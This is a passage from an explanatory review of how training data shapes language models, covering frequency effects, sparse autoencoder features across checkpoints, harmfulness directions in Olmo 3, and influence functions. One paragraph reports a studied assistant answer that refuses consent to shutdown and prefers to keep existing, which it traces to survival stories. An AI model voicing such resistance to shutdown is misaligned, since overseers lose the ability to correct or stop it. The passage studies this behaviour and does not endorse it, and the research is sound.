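For instance, if $\alpha$ is $-1$, 1,000 appears a tenth as often as 100. For nine models trained on these corpora, the team then projected the activations for numbers onto a single line and estimated a scaling factor $\beta$, which is smaller when the line is more compressed. Models trained on corpora where large numbers were more common had less compressed number lines and were better at judging which of two numbers is larger.

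Awad and colleagues describe this as correlational evidence. It is also limited because the nine models were trained on only four corpora, which give only four values of $\alpha$. Corpora with many large numbers probably also differ in other ways, such as how much code or scientific text they contain.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a different property of numbers in *Convergent Evolution*, and they did change the text. In many models, the input representations of numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. In one version of the text, they replaced every number with another drawn at random, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. The number 100, for example, was as common as before but no longer appeared where it made sense.

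The repeating patterns remained in the altered model. But a simple linear classifier could usually read a number's last digit from the normal model's representation, while it did no better than chance with the altered model's. So frequency alone was enough to produce the patterns, but the useful structure depended on the text around the numbers. A geometric pattern that matches corpus counts may therefore reflect little more than those counts. This is a reason to interpret the number line cautiously too, although there is no reason to expect last digits and magnitudes to behave identically.

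### Famous names

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared how often things are named in training text with models' judgments of their popularity. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training text and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products under all their unambiguous names. They kept the 200 least and 200 most frequently mentioned out of 5,000 of each kind, 2,000 in all. They then asked two Olmo models which was more popular in every pair of names within a kind, and turned the answers into a ranking.

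The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking correlated with the corpus counts at 0.80 on average, and the 7-billion-parameter model's at 0.74. Wikipedia page views correlated with the same counts at 0.76. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow popularity on Wikipedia. They don't establish this, because they never correlate the judgments with the page views.

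The choice of names also inflates the overall correlations. Because the sample leaves out the middle of the range, any measure that separates celebrities from unknowns will score well. The larger model's correlation with the counts falls to 0.31 among the 200 rarest names and 0.51 among the 200 most common. The correlations with page views are lower in both groups, at 0.10 and 0.41. This modestly supports the idea that the model's judgments reflect the corpus, especially for obscure names.

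*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) rules out more alternative explanations by testing each fact in both directions. OLMo 2's answers confirm that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Across four symmetric relations, the models' answers confirmed a fact more often when the question started with the common name and ended with the rare one. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. The obscurity of the fact can't explain this, since the fact is the same in both directions. One weakness is that the counts come from an earlier version of Dolma, while OLMo 2 was trained on a different mix.

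Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, went further and altered the frequencies. They studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 212 million times in OLMo 2's corpus and Brazil 67 million, so a model that picks the more familiar name wrongly answers France. They trained models of 163 million parameters on OLMo 2's text with a small set of practice sentences added. Early in training, the models chose the country mentioned more often. Later they chose by position in the question and finally, with enough practice sentences, by size.

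When Chan and colleagues resampled the text so that countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for common names became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also balanced the practice sentences. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the preference in small models, but it isn't conclusive, because balancing the countries also changes the subject matter, with less text about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar. Using a version of Batch Search, the team found the same preference in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at the first checkpoint in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison, but they could not retrain that model. They also measured only the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the model represents frequency internally.

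### Whether frequency is the cause

Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions because they could not afford to retrain the models with different counts. Frequent pairs differ from rare ones in other ways too. Countries and capitals appear in school lessons, news reports and tables, in many wordings, while a celebrity's mother may appear mostly in biographies. Any of these differences might matter more than the number of mentions.

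Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They measured the faithfulness of LREs for 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B and compared it with several predictors. One predictor used only the unfinished sentence "France is known for", with no mention of capitals. From the model's activations, they estimated which words it was likely to produce about France and checked how high "Paris" ranked. Averaged over each relation, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation was 0.46 for co-occurrence in the training text, 0.57 for the frequency of the object and 0.14 for the frequency of the subject.

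These figures don't directly contradict the earlier 0.82, because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, compared ranks instead of values, and counted documents instead of training sequences. Faithfulness also has problems, since it checks only the first token of the answer. For 54 of the 91 people whose university they asked about, the model's answer began with "University", which an LRE can match without identifying any university. Still, the result makes co-occurrence look less special. An LRE may form when the object is one of the main things the model associates with the subject. Frequent co-occurrence could produce that association, or the co-occurrence and the association could both result from what people find worth writing about.

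The counts are also rough. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. To address this, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labels every mention in English Wikipedia, including pronouns, with the person or thing it refers to. The paper also presents models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on the labelled corpus. More than 97% of the passages retrieved using the labels were about the intended person or thing, compared with as few as 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included alternative names.

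With these better counts, co-occurrence of the subject and the answer was again the best predictor of whether a model answered a question correctly, ahead of counts of either name alone and Wikipedia page views. But the models also learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer in their training data, and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. Among very frequent facts, the ones the models got right appeared in more passages that gave both names in full. The wording and timing of the mentions seem to matter as well as their number.

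Two researchers from the LRE study later helped run a retraining experiment on facts. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) identified facts that OLMo 2 models first got right at a particular checkpoint. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced every document in the next stretch of training data that contained both the subject and the object of one of those facts, and trained again. This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving such documents earlier in training made the models learn the facts sooner.

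So co-occurrence helps cause learning but isn't the only cause. Even without the co-occurrences, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the models would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the text. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from co-occurrences in earlier batches, which the team did not change. Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether the models answered correctly but did not fit LREs, so the evidence for the threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences is still only correlational.

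## Watching features respond to the training text and appear across checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) numbers its features, perhaps up to 65,000 for one layer, but doesn't name them. A researcher therefore has to work out what a feature represents before counting examples of it in a corpus. To interpret feature 905, for example, the researcher runs a sample of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature responds most strongly, and describes what they have in common.

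Another language model often writes the description. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled feature 905 in layer 16 of Olmo 3 7B "measurement techniques and imaging" on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many models. The feature is active on about 4% of tokens and makes words like "measuring" and "instrumentation" more likely.

Such labels are useful guesses. Neuronpedia shows two for one feature of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Gemini wrote "grading and assessment", while Claude Haiku 4.5 described words about evaluating students' work. Only the first suggests that the feature might also respond to the grading of timber. Another label on Neuronpedia includes several sentences of Gemini's reasoning before the phrase "adjective sequence detection".

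### One neuron, three meanings

A feature's label can only describe the text that somebody ran through the model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. BERT is an older Google model that represents whole sentences instead of writing new text. The team gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took one list of 768 numbers from the final layer. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

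Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those asking what a song meant. In the Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, its top sentences described characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each collection suggested a clear but different label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the team had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons, but for only 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions in the activations. There is no reason to think the model uses these random directions, so finding a pattern in one collection is poor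 evidence that the model uses a direction to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how the sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore often share a topic only because they are neighbours.

Some patterns did appear in all four collections. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, and of 1.9% in all four. That is far more than chance would produce, but a small fraction of the pairs that seemed to fit the pattern in any one collection.

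Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and online novels, so two of neuron 221's three meanings came from the kinds of text BERT had learned from. A researcher who has the real training corpus but samples only one part of it can still miss some of a neuron's meanings.

SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons, because the fitting process favours features that respond to one kind of thing. A broad corpus also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies probably avoid the illusion because their top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile. It concedes that a neuron could still be misleading if its highest values occurred only in one kind of text.

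### When a stand-in corpus is good enough

The choice of text matters both when fitting an SAE and when collecting passages to label its features. Fitting produces a feature only if it helps reconstruct the activations. If the fitting text never mentions lighthouses, a lighthouse feature wouldn't help, so the SAE won't learn one, even if the language model has learned a lot about lighthouses.

Simple arithmetic shows how rare a concept can be before this becomes a problem. Neuronpedia uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens for Olmo 3 7B, about 3.1 million tokens in all. The SAEs described in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* were fitted to 750 million tokens of the Pile, which is a typical amount for fitting. The table gives the number of times a concept would be expected to appear in each.

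| Text | Tokens | Concept found once per million tokens | Concept found once per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages for labelling Olmo 3 7B's features | 3.1 million | 3 | 0.003 |
| Typical text for fitting an SAE | 750 million | 750 | 0.75 |
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | 5.9 million | 5,930 |

A concept could appear nearly 6,000 times in a model's training data, and the model could have a feature for it, while the text used to fit the SAE contained one example or none. A random sample of the real corpus wouldn't help, because at the same size it would contain just as few. The size of the SAE is also a limit. *Domain Specific SAEs* quotes an estimate from Anthropic that isolating a concept found once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with around a billion working features. The post explores fitting an SAE to text from one domain instead, which takes less compute.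 For a rare feature about lighthouses, a few thousand pages on lighthouses from any source may be better than a slice of the training data.

Almost any broad collection of text contains enough examples of common features. One feature in the 32B model, which Neuronpedia labels "code delimiters", is active on 0.054% of tokens, so even the 2.1 million tokens used for that model should include about 1,100 that activate it.

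A stand-in for the training text is more likely to mislead when it lacks a whole kind of text. The Pile dates from 2020 and has hardly any of the model-written exercises and long worked solutions that Olmo 3 was trained on. Suppose Olmo 3 has a feature for the point in a solution where the writer notices a mistake and starts again. On the Pile, the feature might respond most strongly to interview transcripts and end up with the label "hesitation in speech". Short passages can also mislead, because a feature that depends on something several pages back can't respond properly to 128 tokens, which is about a hundred words.

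### The sparse autoencoders for Olmo 3

Researchers can study Olmo 3's features using its own training text, which is public, but so far they have used other text. Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1025-7B* and *Olmo-3-1125-32B* pages each list an SAE from May 2026, the first by David Chanin and the second by Bartosz Cywinski. The example passages for both SAEs come from a copy of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. Neuronpedia also uses a substitute for Llama 3.1 8B, the public corpus SlimPajama, but it has little choice there because Meta has not published Llama's training text.

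The text used to fit the SAEs may differ from the text in the example passages. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, the model card for the 7B SAEs, lists SAEs for layers 4, 16 and 28 but doesn't name the text used to fit them. For the 32B SAE, Neuronpedia names only the source of the example passages.

Another set of SAEs does come with a description of the text it was trained on. daMS2005, in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, used about 20 million tokens from a sample of an early version of Dolma and from Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data. The SAEs are for the Think version of the model, but the Dolci examples were those for the Instruct version, which doesn't reason before answering. The training text therefore left out the long reasoning examples that most distinguish the Think version. The SAEs' features have no labels yet.

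None of these releases links a feature to documents in Dolma 3, and nobody else seems to have published such links. A first attempt would take little compute, since running the model over three million tokens of Dolma 3 takes no more than running it over the same amount of the Pile. Each example would then come from a document that was at least in the model's training mix.

Finding a feature's strongest response in the entire corpus would require running the model over all of it. Running a model over text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, and for a feature in layer 16 of 32, the run could stop halfway. The search would therefore take roughly a sixth of the computation that Ai2 spent on pretraining.

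### Dating a feature with a crosscoder

With checkpoints, a researcher can also study when a feature formed. If they fit a separate SAE to each checkpoint, they can't track the feature by its number, because each SAE produces its own list of features, and feature 905 in one does not correspond to feature 905 in the next.

A crosscoder is an SAE fitted to several checkpoints at once. It takes in the activations of all the checkpoints for the same token and produces a single list of features. From that list it reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

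$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\, a_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_c = D_c f + b_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the list of activations at checkpoint $c$, $f$ is the shared list of features, and $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. $E_c$ and $D_c$ are tables of numbers for that checkpoint, and $b$ and $b_c$ are fixed lists. Each column of $D_c$ is one feature's direction at checkpoint $c$. The fitting process penalises long directions, so a direction shrinks almost to nothing at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. If the lighthouse feature's direction has lengths of 0.02, 0.03, 0.6 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints, the feature formed mostly between the second and the third.

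Ge, Shu and colleagues applied this to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. To check that the length of a feature's direction is a fair measure of the feature's presence, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from a checkpoint's activations. The classifiers made fewer errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

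Some features were present in the untrained network and mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted once formed. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a repeated pattern is about to continue, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features whose complexity another language model had rated.

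A feature can also exist before the model relies on it. Ge and colleagues studied sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features marking the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. Three features each contributed most to the right answer at different points in training.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated how much worse a model would do at verb agreement at each checkpoint with a feature switched off, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia 1B, they compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for words ending in "-ists" had shares of 45%, 41% and 14%, while a feature for prepositions had 0%, 1% and 99%. The model's accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens,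 so nobody could have told from its test scores that it was now using partly different features to get the answers.

Bayazit and colleagues fitted their Pythia and OLMo crosscoders to 400 million tokens of each model's own training corpus. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, though Pythia's own corpus, the Pile, was available. This probably makes little difference for grammar features, but a feature for something common in the Pile and rare in SlimPajama would be easy to miss.

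### Harmfulness in Olmo 3 7B

The choice of test text can completely change when a feature appears to emerge in training. In 2026 Maruyama and Pace followed the representation of harmful requests through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They used up to 1,000 prompts in each of seven categories, such as violence and privacy violations, and a set of harmless prompts. At every checkpoint they subtracted the average activations for the harmless prompts from the average for each harmful category, which gave a direction for each category without an SAE.

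Maruyama and Pace scored a direction by how often a harmful prompt falls further along it than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The directions scored above 0.9 even in the untrained network. A network with random weights already gives each word a different list of numbers, and harmful prompts share vocabulary, so a direction can separate them from harmless ones without representing harm. When they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in other words, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. On another test, which paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same structure, the untrained network scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and the scores mostly rose with training.

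In other tests, harmfulness appeared much later in training. Directions from step 1,000 or 10,000 worked well during pretraining but poorly on the post-trained models, while directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both. The team also added directions to the activations of the finished Instruct model, which normally refused 32% of the test prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced gibberish or had no predictable effect, but from about step 100,000 they began to change the refusal rate as expected. So harmfulness appears at step 0, about step 80,000 or about step 100,000, depending on the test.

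These dates are approximate because the sampled checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and 100,000 steps apart for the rest of pretraining. The team presents the work as exploratory and has released its code and directions, so others can check the results. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the write-up under the forum's rule against text written or edited with a language model.

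Small measured differences between checkpoints may come only from the sample of text. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* measures how a small change in a middle layer affects a late one, averaged over 25 documents from the Pile. At a single checkpoint, two different sets of 25 documents gave results with a similarity of 0.987, where 1 means identical. Late in training, the similarity between checkpoints 1,814 steps apart was only slightly lower, at 0.974. Anyone working out when a feature appeared needs a baseline like this to tell changes in the model from differences between documents.

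### What a date narrows down

Pythia's batch order is known, so researchers can identify the 2.1 billion tokens the model trained on between two consecutive later checkpoints, or 0.7% of the training run. Most crosscoder estimates of when a feature formed are much less precise. Ge and colleagues' late checkpoints are nearly 14,000 steps apart, or about 29 billion tokens. A feature that Bayazit and colleagues found only at their last Pythia checkpoint could have formed at any point in the preceding 282 billion tokens.

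Even a precise date for a feature's formation doesn't show that the text in that window was unusual. Pythia's developers shuffled the corpus, so any 2.1 billion tokens contain much the same mixture as any others. If most features start to form around step 1,000, the state of the model by then is the more likely reason. Ge and colleagues found that the model first learns how common each token and each pair of tokens is, and they suggest that features form once it has mostly learned this. In Olmo 3, the activations for all seven harmful categories and for the harmless prompts shifted at the same checkpoints, which also suggests a change in the whole model. Text from before the window may matter just as much, and the samples with the most influence on induction heads are spread fairly evenly through training.

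Knowing when a feature changed is more informative if the training text changed at the same time, as it does between Olmo 3's training stages. One of the largest shifts in the harmfulness directions came at the start of post-training, which suggests that the Dolci examples or the new way of training on them caused it, rather than more web text. But Dolci contains too many examples for anyone to read, and knowing when the shift happened doesn't help researchers choose among them. To find out which examples the shift depended on, researchers would have to change them and retrain from the previous checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did for facts.

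## Estimating which training documents shaped an output

Influence functions are the usual substitute for retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a result, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Most work that applies them to language models traces an output, such as an answer, to the training documents that raised or lowered its probability.

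### Deriving the formula

Let the loss $L(z, \theta)$ be a measure of how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts a training example $z$. Suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest average loss over all $N$ examples, and call that average $\bar L(\theta)$. Now give one example a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and find the best weights again:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \right]$$

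Setting $\epsilon$ to $0$ gives ordinary training. Setting it to $1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to $-1/N$ removes the example.

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so the slope of the average loss and the slope of the extra term must cancel out. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives the rate at which the best weights move as the example starts to count for more:

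$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss on $z$ rises as that weight increases. The minus sign reflects that training moves the weights towards lower loss. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, even a small change in the weights raises the loss on the rest of the training data considerably, so one example can't move them far. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this by shrinking the estimated change in those directions.

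The last step is to choose a quantity $f$ to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer. Its gradient $\nabla f$ is how fast $f$ changes with each weight. Combining the two rates gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

If $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, a positive score means giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. Multiplying the score by $-1/N$ predicts the effect of removing the document. The sign flips if $f$ is the loss on the answer, because loss falls as the answer becomes more likely. Some papers define influence as the effect of removal, which also reverses the sign.

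### Removing one number from an average

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. We can treat it as a model with a single weight, $\theta$, because 4 is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$ over the four numbers. For the number 10, the gradient is $\theta - x = 4 - 10 = -6$. The curvature $H$ is 1, and $\nabla f$ is also 1 because the quantity of interest is $\theta$ itself. The influence is therefore $-(-6) \times 1 \times 1 = 6$.

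Removing the 10 corresponds to multiplying by $-1/4$, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 1.5, to 2.5. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, is actually 2, so it falls by 2.

The exact shift for any extra weight $\epsilon$ is $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. The formula gives $6\epsilon$ because it extends the slope of this expression at $\epsilon = 0$ as a straight line. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the data, which lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.75. The formula uses the curvature from before the removal, so it gives a shift of −1.5, while the exact shift is −1.5 divided by 0.75, or −2.

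This error shrinks as the data grow. With a million numbers instead of four, the prediction for removing one of them would be off by about one part in a million. The error is larger when a large group is removed, and for a tenth of the numbers the predicted shift would be 10% too small. For one document in a huge corpus, though, the straight-line approximation is a minor problem compared with the Hessian.

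### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian $H$ with 49 billion billion entries. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take about 100 million terabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. Older methods approximate $H^{-1}\nabla f$ through repeated small corrections, without constructing the full matrix. This can take thousands of steps for every output, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

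*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which simplifies the Hessian.

- It uses a related table, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never curves downwards, and adds a small constant so that the table always has an inverse.
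- It treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own, much smaller table.
- Within a layer, the gradient from one token is the product of the activations coming in and the error signals coming back from the output. EK-FAC starts by assuming that these vary independently. The layer's table can then be built from one small table for the activations and another for the error signals.
- It finds the main directions of the two small tables and measures how much the gradients really vary along each combination of them. This measurement is the "eigenvalue correction", and plain K-FAC leaves it out.

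A layer with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its full table would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. The two small tables have 116 million entries in total.

Grosse and colleagues applied this only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, and treated the attention heads as fixed. Their scores therefore omit any influence that passes through changes to the attention heads.

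### The cost of scoring a whole corpus

Even after the Hessian is handled, each document still needs its own gradient. Computing that gradient requires running the model forwards and then backwards over the text, which is the same work as training on it. Scoring a whole corpus for one answer therefore takes about as much compute as a full pass of training.

A training document's gradient doesn't depend on the answer being traced, so researchers can compute it once and use it for many answers. Grosse and colleagues compressed the answers' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compared all of them with each training passage as they went through the text. Researchers who want to trace another answer later have to go through the text again.

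*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* avoids this by storing the documents' gradients instead. Its method, TrackStar, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving which gradients point the same way. The stored gradients for 365 million passages took 87 terabytes. Each new question then requires only one new gradient and a comparison with the index. At the same size per document, an index of the 1.26 billion unique documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 300 terabytes, and building it would still require the first pass.

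TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length. Without this step, long and irrelevant passages ranked highest because their gradients were large. In one comparison that left out TrackStar's Hessian correction, scaling raised the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages from 1.5% to 39.3%.

### Studies by developers with private data

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic searched the company's pretraining data for passages that made a conversational assistant's answers more likely in four pretrained models, which had 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million 512-token passages.

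In one answer, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top passages included one about Anglican churches in colonial America and another about an Israeli coalition government, which shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Stories about wanting to survive seem to have shaped the largest model's answer, regardless of their wording.

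The scores also show that one document usually matters little. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the passage would make the whole answer about 10% more likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare for the eight answers the team plotted, and none reached 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. So a few passages matter far more than most, but an answer typically depends on many passages.

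Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions and solve simple maths problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million documents from Cohere's pretraining data by their estimated influence on the model's answers to 40 questions of each type.

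The answer to a factual question appeared in that question's 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. The answer to a maths problem appeared in the top 500 for 7.4% of the smaller model's problems and none of the larger model's, even though answers to some of the steps were elsewhere in the sample.

The top documents for maths did contain methods. Documents that explained how to calculate the slope of a line, in formulas or in code, reached the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers. To check whether the problems' similar wording explained this, Ruis and colleagues used questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such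 correlation.

The researchers could score only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so they may have missed rare documents containing the worked answers. They consider this unlikely for problems as simple as $(7-4) \times 7$, which seems reasonable. Cohere released the weights of a later version of the larger model, and the team published some of the influential documents. But outsiders couldn't repeat the search, because the rest of the pretraining data is private.

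### Influence and facts

The TrackStar team at Google DeepMind trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a public corpus of 160 billion tokens, and searched the whole corpus to trace 5,415 facts. BM25, the keyword formula, put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

They then tested whether the retrieved passages affected the model by training the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measuring the change in the correct answer's probability. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved had a larger effect (0.90%) than sentences known to state the fact (0.52%).

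This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because a single training step follows the gradient and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients. The test also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which might differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start.

Some of the passages suggest how the model guesses. When it correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian first name. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results look like errors. For example, the top passage for Cadillac's origins in Detroit was an advertisement for a comics podcast.

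### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 allowed researchers outside a large company to do this kind of study on a model they hadn't trained. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of the pretraining mix helped the 7-billion-parameter model reason about people. The researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech, considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores by category.

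A classifier had sorted the web pages and PDFs in the mix into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 combinations, such as "social life" in the format "Q&A forum". The team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each combination, about 5.7 million in total, and used TrackStar to score them against four multiple-choice tests. They computed the documents' gradients on the base model and the questions' gradients on the Instruct version, which left out any effect of post-training. The whole project used about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

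*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the team's project page, compares how the four tests' scores are distributed over the 576 categories. Three of the tests had similar distributions, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86. The fourth, SocialIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning, had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with the others. The most helpful category for SocialIQA was "customer support" pages about literature, which are short and full of "I" and "you". The table gives this category's score for each test, in standard deviations from the average category.

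| Test | Subject | Score of literature/customer support | Extra accuracy lost after targeted forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | +16.0 | 1.60 points |
| ARC-Challenge | Science reasoning | −1.9 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social science knowledge | −7.3 | 0.17 points |
| MMLU STEM | Science and maths knowledge | −5.8 | 0.20 points |

The last column comes from a check on the scores, which Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes as a test of whether deleting the data would make the model worse. The team gave the finished Olmo 3 base model extra training to make it forget chosen documents, rather than retraining it without them. They compared forgetting the most influential documents in a topic with forgetting random ones from the same topic. On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents caused a clearly larger drop in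 accuracy. The differences on the two MMLU tests were close to zero, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting the random documents did slightly more damage.

There is reasonable evidence that the scores identify text that matters for social reasoning, but little evidence that they do so for the other three tests. One possible reason is that the sample left out the sources most likely to help with science. The team excluded the separate collections of code, maths, arXiv papers and Wikipedia because the categories were designed for web pages.

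Of the 20 categories with the highest scores for SocialIQA, half were conversational text and half were long explanatory text such as documentation, although Ai2's article emphasises dialogue and writing about personal relationships. The scores are averages per document, so a category can rank first while making up a tiny part of the corpus.

### Why the scores can be wrong

The formula assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss. Developers stop well before that, and many settings of the weights fit the training text about equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the scores failed to match actual retraining, or changed with the network's depth and width, the batch size and the order of the data. Retraining on the same text with a different random seed also produces a different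 model, and this difference can easily hide the effect of one document.

Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match retraining poorly. Building on work by Juhan Bae and others, they argue that the scores instead estimate how the finished model would change if it adjusted to one document while keeping its weights and its predictions on other text close to what they were. In an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC estimated this adjustment about as well as the slower method and better than simply comparing gradients.

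That makes the scores meaningful, but it doesn't show that the scores describe what happened in training, and Grosse and colleagues say they did not test this. They expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. Chen and colleagues' retraining experiments with induction heads suggest that the scores can still be useful in such cases.

Some direct comparisons with retraining are more encouraging. Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring examples from a fine-tuning dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed examples chosen at random or by gradient similarity. But fine-tuning is an easier case than pretraining, because the dataset is much smaller and the model is trained on it last. Even in fine-tuning, attribution methods don't rank consistently. Matlin and colleagues cite DATE-LM,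 a 2025 benchmark by Cathy Jiao and others, as evidence that the methods behave differently from task to task.

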